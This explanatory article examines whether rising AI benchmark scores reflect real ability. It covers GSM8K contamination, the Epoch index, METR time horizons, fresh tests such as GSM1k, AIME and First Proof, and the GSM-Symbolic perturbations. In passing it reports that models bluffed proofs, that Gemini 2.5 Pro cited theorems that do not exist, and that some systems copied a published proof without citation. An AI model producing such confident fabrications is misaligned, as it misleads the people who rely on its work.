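# Perturbation studies and failure counterexamples as evidence against AI benchmark trends

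## What benchmark trends claim and how failure studies challenge them

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, to score and compare AI models. This section concerns language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their scores have risen for years, both on single benchmarks and on averages over many. Forecasters, companies and regulators now use this overall trend to gauge how fast AI is advancing.

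Other research gives reason to doubt these trends. In a perturbation study, researchers change a test question in a controlled way and measure how accuracy changes. Other researchers collect counterexamples, specific tasks that a model fails although its scores suggest it should succeed. Whether such failures count against a trend depends on what the trend is taken to show, which depends on how scores are produced.

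### Scoring a model on GSM8K

Several of the best-known perturbation studies start from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that OpenAI researchers released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Hired workers wrote the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The researchers judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The dataset has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

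In one sample problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person eats. Four times two dozen is eight dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

To score a model, a researcher gives it the text of each test problem, lets it write a solution, and has a program compare the final number with the answer key. The score is the share of problems where the two match. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a project that ran many models through common tests, also counted exact matches.

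Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, which checking only the final answer does not detect. They also estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. Even an error rate that low could obscure small differences between scores in the high nineties.

A score also depends on the particular questions in the test. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes an early version of a very small model that solved around 50% of the GSM8K test problems but more than 87% of an easier, machine-written set. Both sets were grade-school arithmetic.

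The same work shows that a forecast based on scores can be badly wrong. Cobbe and colleagues had extended the trend in accuracy with model size and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of the test. Two years later, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, more than seven million times fewer, reached 81.5%. Much of the gain came from training on synthetic problems that a larger model had written in imitation of sample ones. The forecast was too pessimistic, but the success is ambiguous because intensive training on one type of problem can raise a score without a matching gain in broader mathematical ability. Researchers discuss this as a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

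### Contamination

Cobbe and colleagues put GSM8K on a public website with its answers. Developers train language models on text from the web, so the test questions, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may produce the 6 in Beth's problem from memorized text, and its score then overstates how well it would do on a new problem.

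Practice of the TinyGSM kind differs from seeing the test questions themselves, since a model can train on thousands of similar problems without seeing one from the test. Test makers worry about both. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell, head of policy at the data company Scale AI, who said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that Scale had therefore withheld the questions of its new chemistry benchmark. Scale has an interest in saying so because it builds private tests, but withholding questions is a standard remedy. A fresh test set rules out recall, because its questions were written or first published after the model's training.

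### Ordinary models and reasoning models

An ordinary language model can do much better when it writes out its working before answering. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps. Even with the steps, one mistake tended to ruin the rest of a solution because the model had no way to correct its own errors.

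A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and the chain can include false starts, checks and corrections. Developers typically train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final answer and strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates the first such models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. Later systems may therefore not share a failure that researchers found in the non-reasoning models of 2023, and only testing those systems can show whether they do.

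### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, so tracking progress over many years requires linking old benchmarks to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

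The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The three numbers give an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

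Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's index. The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's figures, lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 122. The rise of 52 points is approximate because older scores can move by a few points whenever Epoch refits the index. The pace has also changed. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

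Two benchmarks in Epoch's worked example show what such a rise means for scores. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Going from 122 to 174 in the formula raises the expected score from under 1% to over 99% on ARC-AGI, and from about 13% to about 91% on WeirdML. Even after this large gain, about 9% of the marks on WeirdML are still missing, and the index doesn't show where.

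Epoch AI likens the ECI to an IQ test because it aims to measure a broad underlying capability rather than specific skills. It acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would lead the ECI to overestimate some models. A single score can also hide differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 overall on an earlier fit, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

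### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

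METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to human time. In simplified form the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

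Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays figures from METR's report on GPT-5, which put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. If the curve held all the way up, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizon because an accurate one would need many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones, so the half-minute figure is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that occasional failures on quick tasks are compatible with a two-hour 50% horizon.

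The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, however, it corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so there is little data on long tasks for fitting a curve.

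METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

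Time horizons below the 16-hour limit also have wide margins of error. In March, METR (2026) suggested that noise in the human times could have inflated the best models' 50% horizons. Correcting for it might lower them by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple also does not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

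The horizon also applies to a particular kind of work, since METR's standard suite consists mainly of self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Even within the suite, a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

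A rise in the ECI means that expected scores have gone up across its benchmarks. A longer time horizon means that a model succeeds at a stated rate on tasks in METR's suite that take people longer. Neither shows that models succeed on every task, and wider claims about research or office work need an argument that the tested tasks resemble that work.

### The kinds of failure evidence

Beth's cookies can illustrate most of the ways in which researchers have tried to expose a gap between score and ability.

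- Fresh questions: researchers write new problems of similar difficulty that no model can have seen in training.
- Changed wording or numbers: Beth becomes Omar and the 16 people become 12, as in GSM-Symbolic, a set of variants on GSM8K by researchers at Apple.
- Irrelevant additions: the problem now mentions that Beth's oven is seven years old, and the answer is still 6.
- Altered methods: 15 people share the cookies and one takes a double portion, so dividing by the number of people gives the wrong answer.
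- Reversed facts: a model that has learned that A is B gets a question that starts from B.
- Larger puzzles: the rules stay the same while the number of pieces grows, as in a later study of reasoning models at Apple.
- Simple everyday questions: people find the answer obvious, and models with high scores miss it.

### Three readings of a failure

If a model fails one of these tests and the test is sound, the trend might be wrong because scores have risen for some reason other than improvement in the ability being tested, such as contamination. In that case, newer models would do hardly better than older ones on fresh or altered questions, which a large drop in one model's score does not establish.

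The score might instead be inflated while the improvement is real. Suppose an older model scores 70% on a public test and 55% on fresh questions, and a newer one scores 95% and 80%. Both public scores are 15 points too high, but the newer model is 25 points better on either set. METR's time horizon measurements seem to be similar. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of the second kind, because METR may have assigned stronger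 people to the harder tasks.

Ability might instead be uneven, a pattern that researchers call jagged competence, in which case high averages and surprising failures could both be accurate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own use of AI agents, estimated that they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Over the same year, their estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this sort to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. This is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of office work. But OpenAI's estimate for the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is evidence against the idea that the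 improvement exists only on benchmarks.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That comparison could still hold if scores were inflated by a constant amount, but if the inflation grew over the same period, some of the apparent acceleration would be an artefact. New questions offer the most direct check, because models cannot recall the answers and, if researchers match the questions well, the difficulty stays the same.

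## Fresh test sets and the score drops they reveal

Researchers can estimate how much a benchmark score is inflated by testing a model on both the old questions and a matched set of new ones, then measuring the drop. Recht and colleagues did this for image-recognition models in 2019, building new versions of two standard test sets, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K.

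A gap can come from more than inflation:

score on old questions − score on new questions = inflation + extra difficulty of the new questions + chance

Researchers observe only the total score drop. Using many questions keeps the effect of chance small, and careful matching should keep the difference in difficulty small, so most of the drop should come from inflation. That inflation can come from leaked test questions or from practice on similar questions, as with TinyGSM.

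### How Scale AI wrote and matched GSM1k

Scale AI, where Zhang and colleagues worked, spent about $180,000 on hiring annotators in the United States. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps, used only the four basic operations and had a positive whole number as its answer. Annotators were told not to paraphrase the examples or use chatbots. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the solver must find the price at which he should sell each share, which is $44.

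Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this step and 1,375 passed a final audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, which could have made the arithmetic harder for models. The researchers therefore removed another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets similar in size, leaving 1,205.

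To check that GSM1k matches GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. They picked the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. If GSM1k is slightly easier, as those averages suggest, the gap between models' scores on the two sets understates how inflated their GSM8K scores are. But with only 14 people, whose results varied by about one problem around each average, the timed test could not have detected a modest difference in difficulty in either direction.

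The researchers also tested models too old to have trained on GSM8K, including GPT-2, and found almost no gap between their scores on the two test sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult, because the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either one.

Scale AI kept the questions private but promised to release them by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models had reached 95%. Testing a company's model still meant sending the questions to that company's servers. The researchers doubted that developers would train on the questions, but held back a few finished problems in case they did.

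### Which models dropped

The largest reported drop depends on the version of the paper. In the first version, from May 2024, the researchers used 1,250 problems and reported drops of up to 13 points. For the revised version, they used the final set of 1,205 problems and raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens, because the lower limit had cut off some models' working. The largest drop in that version was 8 points. The scores below are percentages from the revised version, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

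| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
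| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With test sets of this size, two scores near 80% can differ by about three points by chance alone. The drops at the top of the table are well outside that range. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new questions at almost every size and release, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The frontier models of the time hardly dropped, and some, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did slightly better on the new set.

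The last column is a reason not to rely on the figure for any single model. A standard test prompt begins with a few solved examples, here taken from GSM8K's training problems. When the researchers used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format, the gap for Phi-3-medium disappeared and one appeared for Gemini 1.5 Pro. DeepSeek-Math 7B's score on GSM8K itself rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the grading program marks a right answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns across model families.

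Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 solved half of the problems in GSM1k, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Long-run progress was also almost the same on both sets. From the largest GPT-2 to GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 0.9% to 93.1% on GSM8K and from 0.7% to 92.9% on GSM1k. Contamination inflated some models' scores by a few points, but it cannot explain a rise of that size on questions the models had never seen.

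### Whether memorization caused the gap

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it would be to produce a given text. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average log-likelihood of the GSM8K test questions:

(1/c) × Σ log p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

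Here c is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by it allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. If memorization caused the gaps, scores should have dropped most for the models that assigned GSM8K's text the highest probability per character.

They did tend to, but the relationship is loose. The paper gives its strength as 0.36, which it calls a rank correlation in some places and the square of one in others. A correlation of 0.36 would be modest, but if 0.36 is the square, the correlation is 0.6. The same analysis reports a Kendall's tau of 0.29, which fits a correlation of 0.36 better.

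Several models break the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest likelihood of any model and its instruction-trained variant assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose developers published their training data and found a few GSM8K questions in it, assigned the benchmark a high likelihood but had hardly any gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned GSM8K a fairly low likelihood. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and the researchers suspect this passed on information about the right reasoning without the questions themselves. Developers can also inflate a score by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

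The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous, because a model may have seen every GSM8K question and still show no drop if it could have solved them without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for frontier models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and they think the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of its largest model alone. This inference is plausible but rests on one model.

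### New exams: AIME 2024 and 2025

Writing a matched test set is expensive, and the set stays fresh only while it is secret. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year that their organisers have already checked for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that runs models on each competition within hours or days of its end and publishes the problems, code and answers. The paper reports tests of more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions. In contests that require only a final answer, models answered each problem four times, and their scores are averaged over those attempts.

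The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad, and its problems have numerical answers. AIME 2024 had become a popular benchmark, and its problems were widely available online. To check whether scores on it were inflated, MathArena plotted each model's AIME 2024 score against its AIME 2025 score.

One exam might have been harder than the other, so they used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a contestant at a certain percentile solved 50% of the problems in 2024 and 60% in 2025. A model that scored 60% on the 2025 exam should then have scored about 50% on the 2024 exam. If it scored 65%, the extra 15 points suggest that its 2024 score was inflated. Many models exceeded the 2024 score predicted from human results, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded it by about 40. The gap between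 the two years was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student tournament run from Harvard and MIT.

The same problems are not always hard for people and models, so the human line is an imperfect correction. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and three that happened to suit models would move a score by 10 points. All the models were tested on the same exams, so agreement among them does not rule out this kind of chance effect. The HMMT result makes contamination the more likely explanation, since developers had less reason to train on that tournament.

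New exams can also contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI search tool and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, and of 1 of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems. Most of the matches were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the matches did not affect the overall results.

HMMT 2025 also shows progress on questions that the earlier models cannot have seen. Models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10% on it. Scores rose sharply with o1 and the reasoning models that followed. GPT-5 later reached 88.3% on HMMT and 95.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 66.8% and 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. But OpenAI released GPT-5 six months after those contests, so they were no longer fresh tests.

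### Proofs at the 2025 olympiads

Checking only final answers can miss flawed reasoning, so the MathArena team also had people grade full proofs. The graders wrote a marking scheme that gave points for partial progress. They marked each solution twice, independently, without seeing the models' names.

*Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested models on writing proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Some models treated a request for a proof as if it asked for a number, or drew the box meant for a final answer around the entire proof. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not find a proof, it often cited theorems that do not exist. The boxing suggests that training on answer-only problems had shaped how the models wrote, an effect that comparing AIME scores would not have revealed.

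The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) followed in July. Balunovic and colleagues tested six public models on it. For each submission, a model wrote 32 attempts and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and graders scored only the winner. Out of 42 points, GPT-5 averaged 16.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3, o3 7.0, o4-mini 6.0, Grok 4 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1 2.9. A bronze medal required 19 points. After looking through some of the discarded attempts, one grader estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament.

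Grok 4 averaged 90% on four answer-only competitions but 12% on these olympiad proof problems, where it often submitted an answer with no explanation. A high score on final answers can therefore be a poor predictor of proof writing. The gap doesn't measure how inflated the answer-only scores are, because the olympiad problems are harder and a proof requires more than a final answer.

The format errors had become rarer since the spring. Unreleased systems may already have been much further ahead than released ones. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that an OpenAI model scored 35 points at the same olympiad, a gold medal score. MathArena's table does not include that result.

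### Unpublished research problems

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from current research that mathematicians have solved but not published. The project released ten of these in February and kept the answers encrypted until the 13th of that month. This was a trial run without formal grading. According to The Sociable, public systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct. OpenAI claimed that a model still in training had probably solved six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those solutions. OpenAI ran the attempt itself with human experts involved, so outsiders could not tell how much the model had done alone.

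*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure for the second round. The organisers ran four systems themselves, giving them 24 hours for ten problems and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised solutions as they would review journal papers, with at least two specialists on each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

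The individual totals are less certain than the overall seven. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives four to five for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and six to seven for the best system, ProofCouncil, because some solutions fell on the border between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil is a harness, meaning software that calls one or more models many times and checks their work. Its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six for their system and four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The paper leaves out one problem on which repeated timeouts stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything.

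These scores are not an estimate of the share of research problems that AI can solve, because the organisers first tried candidate problems on several public models and kept ten that none of them solved. If they screen each round with the latest models, the problems will get harder as the models improve, and scores will understate progress.

A new problem can also have a solution that is mostly in the literature already. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved, reworded so that nobody could apply his published result directly. Three systems solved it by translating his earlier proof into the new setting. Some of the solutions followed his paper line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. Adapting a long proof is a useful skill and takes more than recalling an answer. But Abouzaid and colleagues observed that systems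 did best when a problem resembled results already in the literature, and a fresh test does not remove that dependence. On another problem, in stochastic equations, one system found a correct approach that differed from the authors' own and impressed the referees.

Problems are no longer fresh once the organisers publish the solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (October 2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems in the second batch. One was a partial result, and the other nine were checked by an AI verifier rather than human referees. The solutions had been public since June, so these passes are much weaker evidence than passes in the original test.

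First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third round on 14 October. Again about 30 specialists graded solutions to ten problems, but this time wrong solutions received negative marks, so a system would do better to leave a problem blank than to bluff. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports how many problems each system solved with an average correctness mark of at least 0.5. By that measure, ProofCouncil passed nine and GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, passed seven. Two other harnesses, MerLean and Anthropic's Siege, passed four and three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none.

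First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a base model for both ProofCouncil, which solved nine problems, and MerLean, which solved four. A fresh test measures the whole system, so a low score may reflect a poor harness as much as a weak model.

### Newer models and the gap

It is hard to say whether score inflation has grown or shrunk, because the tests have changed along with the models. The best models of 2024 showed almost no gap on grade-school arithmetic, while many models tested in 2025 showed gaps of 10 to 20 points on the AIME. The larger gaps need not mean that contamination got worse. GPT-4o could solve grade-school problems whether or not it had seen them, so leaked answers would not have helped it. Leaks matter most on problems that a model cannot yet solve reliably. If so, the gap on a given test should close as models improve, and a new gap should appear when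 they are given a harder test.

First Proof has no matching older test set, so it provides scores but can't show a score drop. Its scores have risen quickly. By the organisers' count, OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems in October than in June. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the marking changed, and two problems out of ten is a small difference. Even so, OpenAI's publicly available model went from four or five passes to seven in about four months, on problems whose solutions nobody had published. If better scores came only from leaked questions, there would be no reason to expect this improvement.

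Benchmark scores may be more inflated for open-weight models. First Proof cites an Epoch AI estimate from May that these models trail closed ones by roughly four months on general benchmarks. Its referees judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind. Inflated benchmark scores could explain the difference, and the largest drops on GSM1k were also mostly among smaller open models. But the First Proof comparison covers one open model in one harness, and open models could be weaker at research mathematics in particular even if their other scores are not inflated. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

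## Changing the names and numbers in a problem

Scale AI had to pay people to write every GSM1k problem, and could only approximately match the difficulty of GSM8K. A cheaper approach is to keep an old problem and change its details. New names and numbers should have little effect on the score of a model that can solve the problem, but should lower the score of a model that partly relies on having memorized the original.

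*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. Five of the six researchers worked at Apple. Many people have since cited the study as evidence that language models do not reason, but two later teams argued that its statistics do not support that conclusion.

### From question to template

In one of the original questions, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 14. To make a template, the researchers replaced the names and numbers with variables and gave each variable a range of possible values. They also wrote conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a division to come out as a whole number. A program can then fill in new values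 and calculate the answer. In one version the child has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the tube held 90 balls.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten samples from each template by hand. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two of the tested models answered correctly, since such a question may be faulty.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions, making 50 test sets. Every prompt began with eight solved examples and asked the model to work step by step. Most models ran with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. A model then gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question, so any difference in its scores between test sets comes from the questions. OpenAI's two o1 models did not offer this setting.

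### Scores on 25 models

The study tested four OpenAI models and 21 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The standard deviation measures how much a model's score varied across the 50 new test sets. The last two columns show results for harder versions of the questions, with one or two added clauses.

| Model | Original 100 | New versions | Standard deviation | One clause added | Two clauses added |
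|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.0 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

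Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that every model did worse on the new versions, but their full results show that scores fell for 22 models and rose for three. Most of the drops were between 3 and 12 points, though GPT-4o's was only 0.1. As with GSM1k, the drops are small compared with the differences between models. The smallest Gemma model scored 11% on the original questions and 8% on the new ones, while GPT-4o scored 95% on both.

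Scores also varied between the 50 new test sets. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, although every set required the same reasoning steps.

The researchers then changed names and numbers separately. Scores varied less when only the names changed, and the original score was near the middle of that range. Changing the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread, and changing both had the largest effect. The researchers still called the variation from names alone "striking and concerning", because they would not expect it from a grade-school student who understood the mathematics, though they did not test any students.

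### Adding clauses

One question in GSM-Symbolic asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $6 plus $25, or $31. The harder versions add conditions:

- With one added clause, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes. The call now costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24.
- With a second added clause, any bill over $10 gets a 25% discount, which brings the cost down to $18.

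Smaller models did far worse on these versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and to 44.8% with two. GPT-4o and o1-mini lost only a few points, most of them when the second clause was added. o1-preview did slightly better on both harder versions than on the basic one.

The researchers trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, made from a separate set of templates. Its score on such questions improved slightly, but its score on the hardest questions, which had two added clauses, fell. They concluded that simply adding training data would not improve models' reasoning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from training one small model, and o1-preview's 94% on the hardest questions shows that some change in training or method could overcome the difficulty.

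### The argument for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They stress novelty because a model might otherwise be repeating a solution it has already seen. They hypothesize that current models do not reason in this sense but "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data", which they call pattern matching. This is more than memorizing sentences, since a model could match an abstract sequence of steps and apply it to new wording.

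The researchers gave three pieces of evidence from these experiments. First, scores changed with the names and numbers in the template, which should not happen if a model is following a formal procedure. Second, for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the upper end of the range of scores on the new versions, which might be a sign of contamination. Third, scores fell faster and varied more as the researchers added clauses, as they would expect if close matches in the training data became harder to find. Scores dropped much more on a further test, GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant statement to each problem.

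### How much variation chance would produce

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) objected that none of this evidence is surprising for a model that reasons correctly but occasionally makes a slip. Suppose a model has the same probability p of answering any question correctly. Its scores on different sets of 100 questions will then vary with a standard deviation, in percentage points, of

100 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

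For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.821, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with a measured 3.4. For GPT-4o, it gives 2.2, compared with a measured 1.9. The best and worst of 50 random sets typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the 15-point range for Phi-3.5-mini is about what its standard deviation would produce.

Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the measured variation is slightly smaller than the formula predicts because questions from the same template are related. A model may solve nearly every version of an easy template and almost none of a hard one, and such templates add little to the variation between sets.

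The formula also explains why adding clauses would make scores vary more. The value of p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so variation increases as a score falls from 90% towards 50%. This may not account for the whole increase, since the formula gives 5.0 points for Phi-3.5-mini with two added clauses and the measured figure was 6.3. Results for individual questions might have explained the difference, but Apple had not released them.

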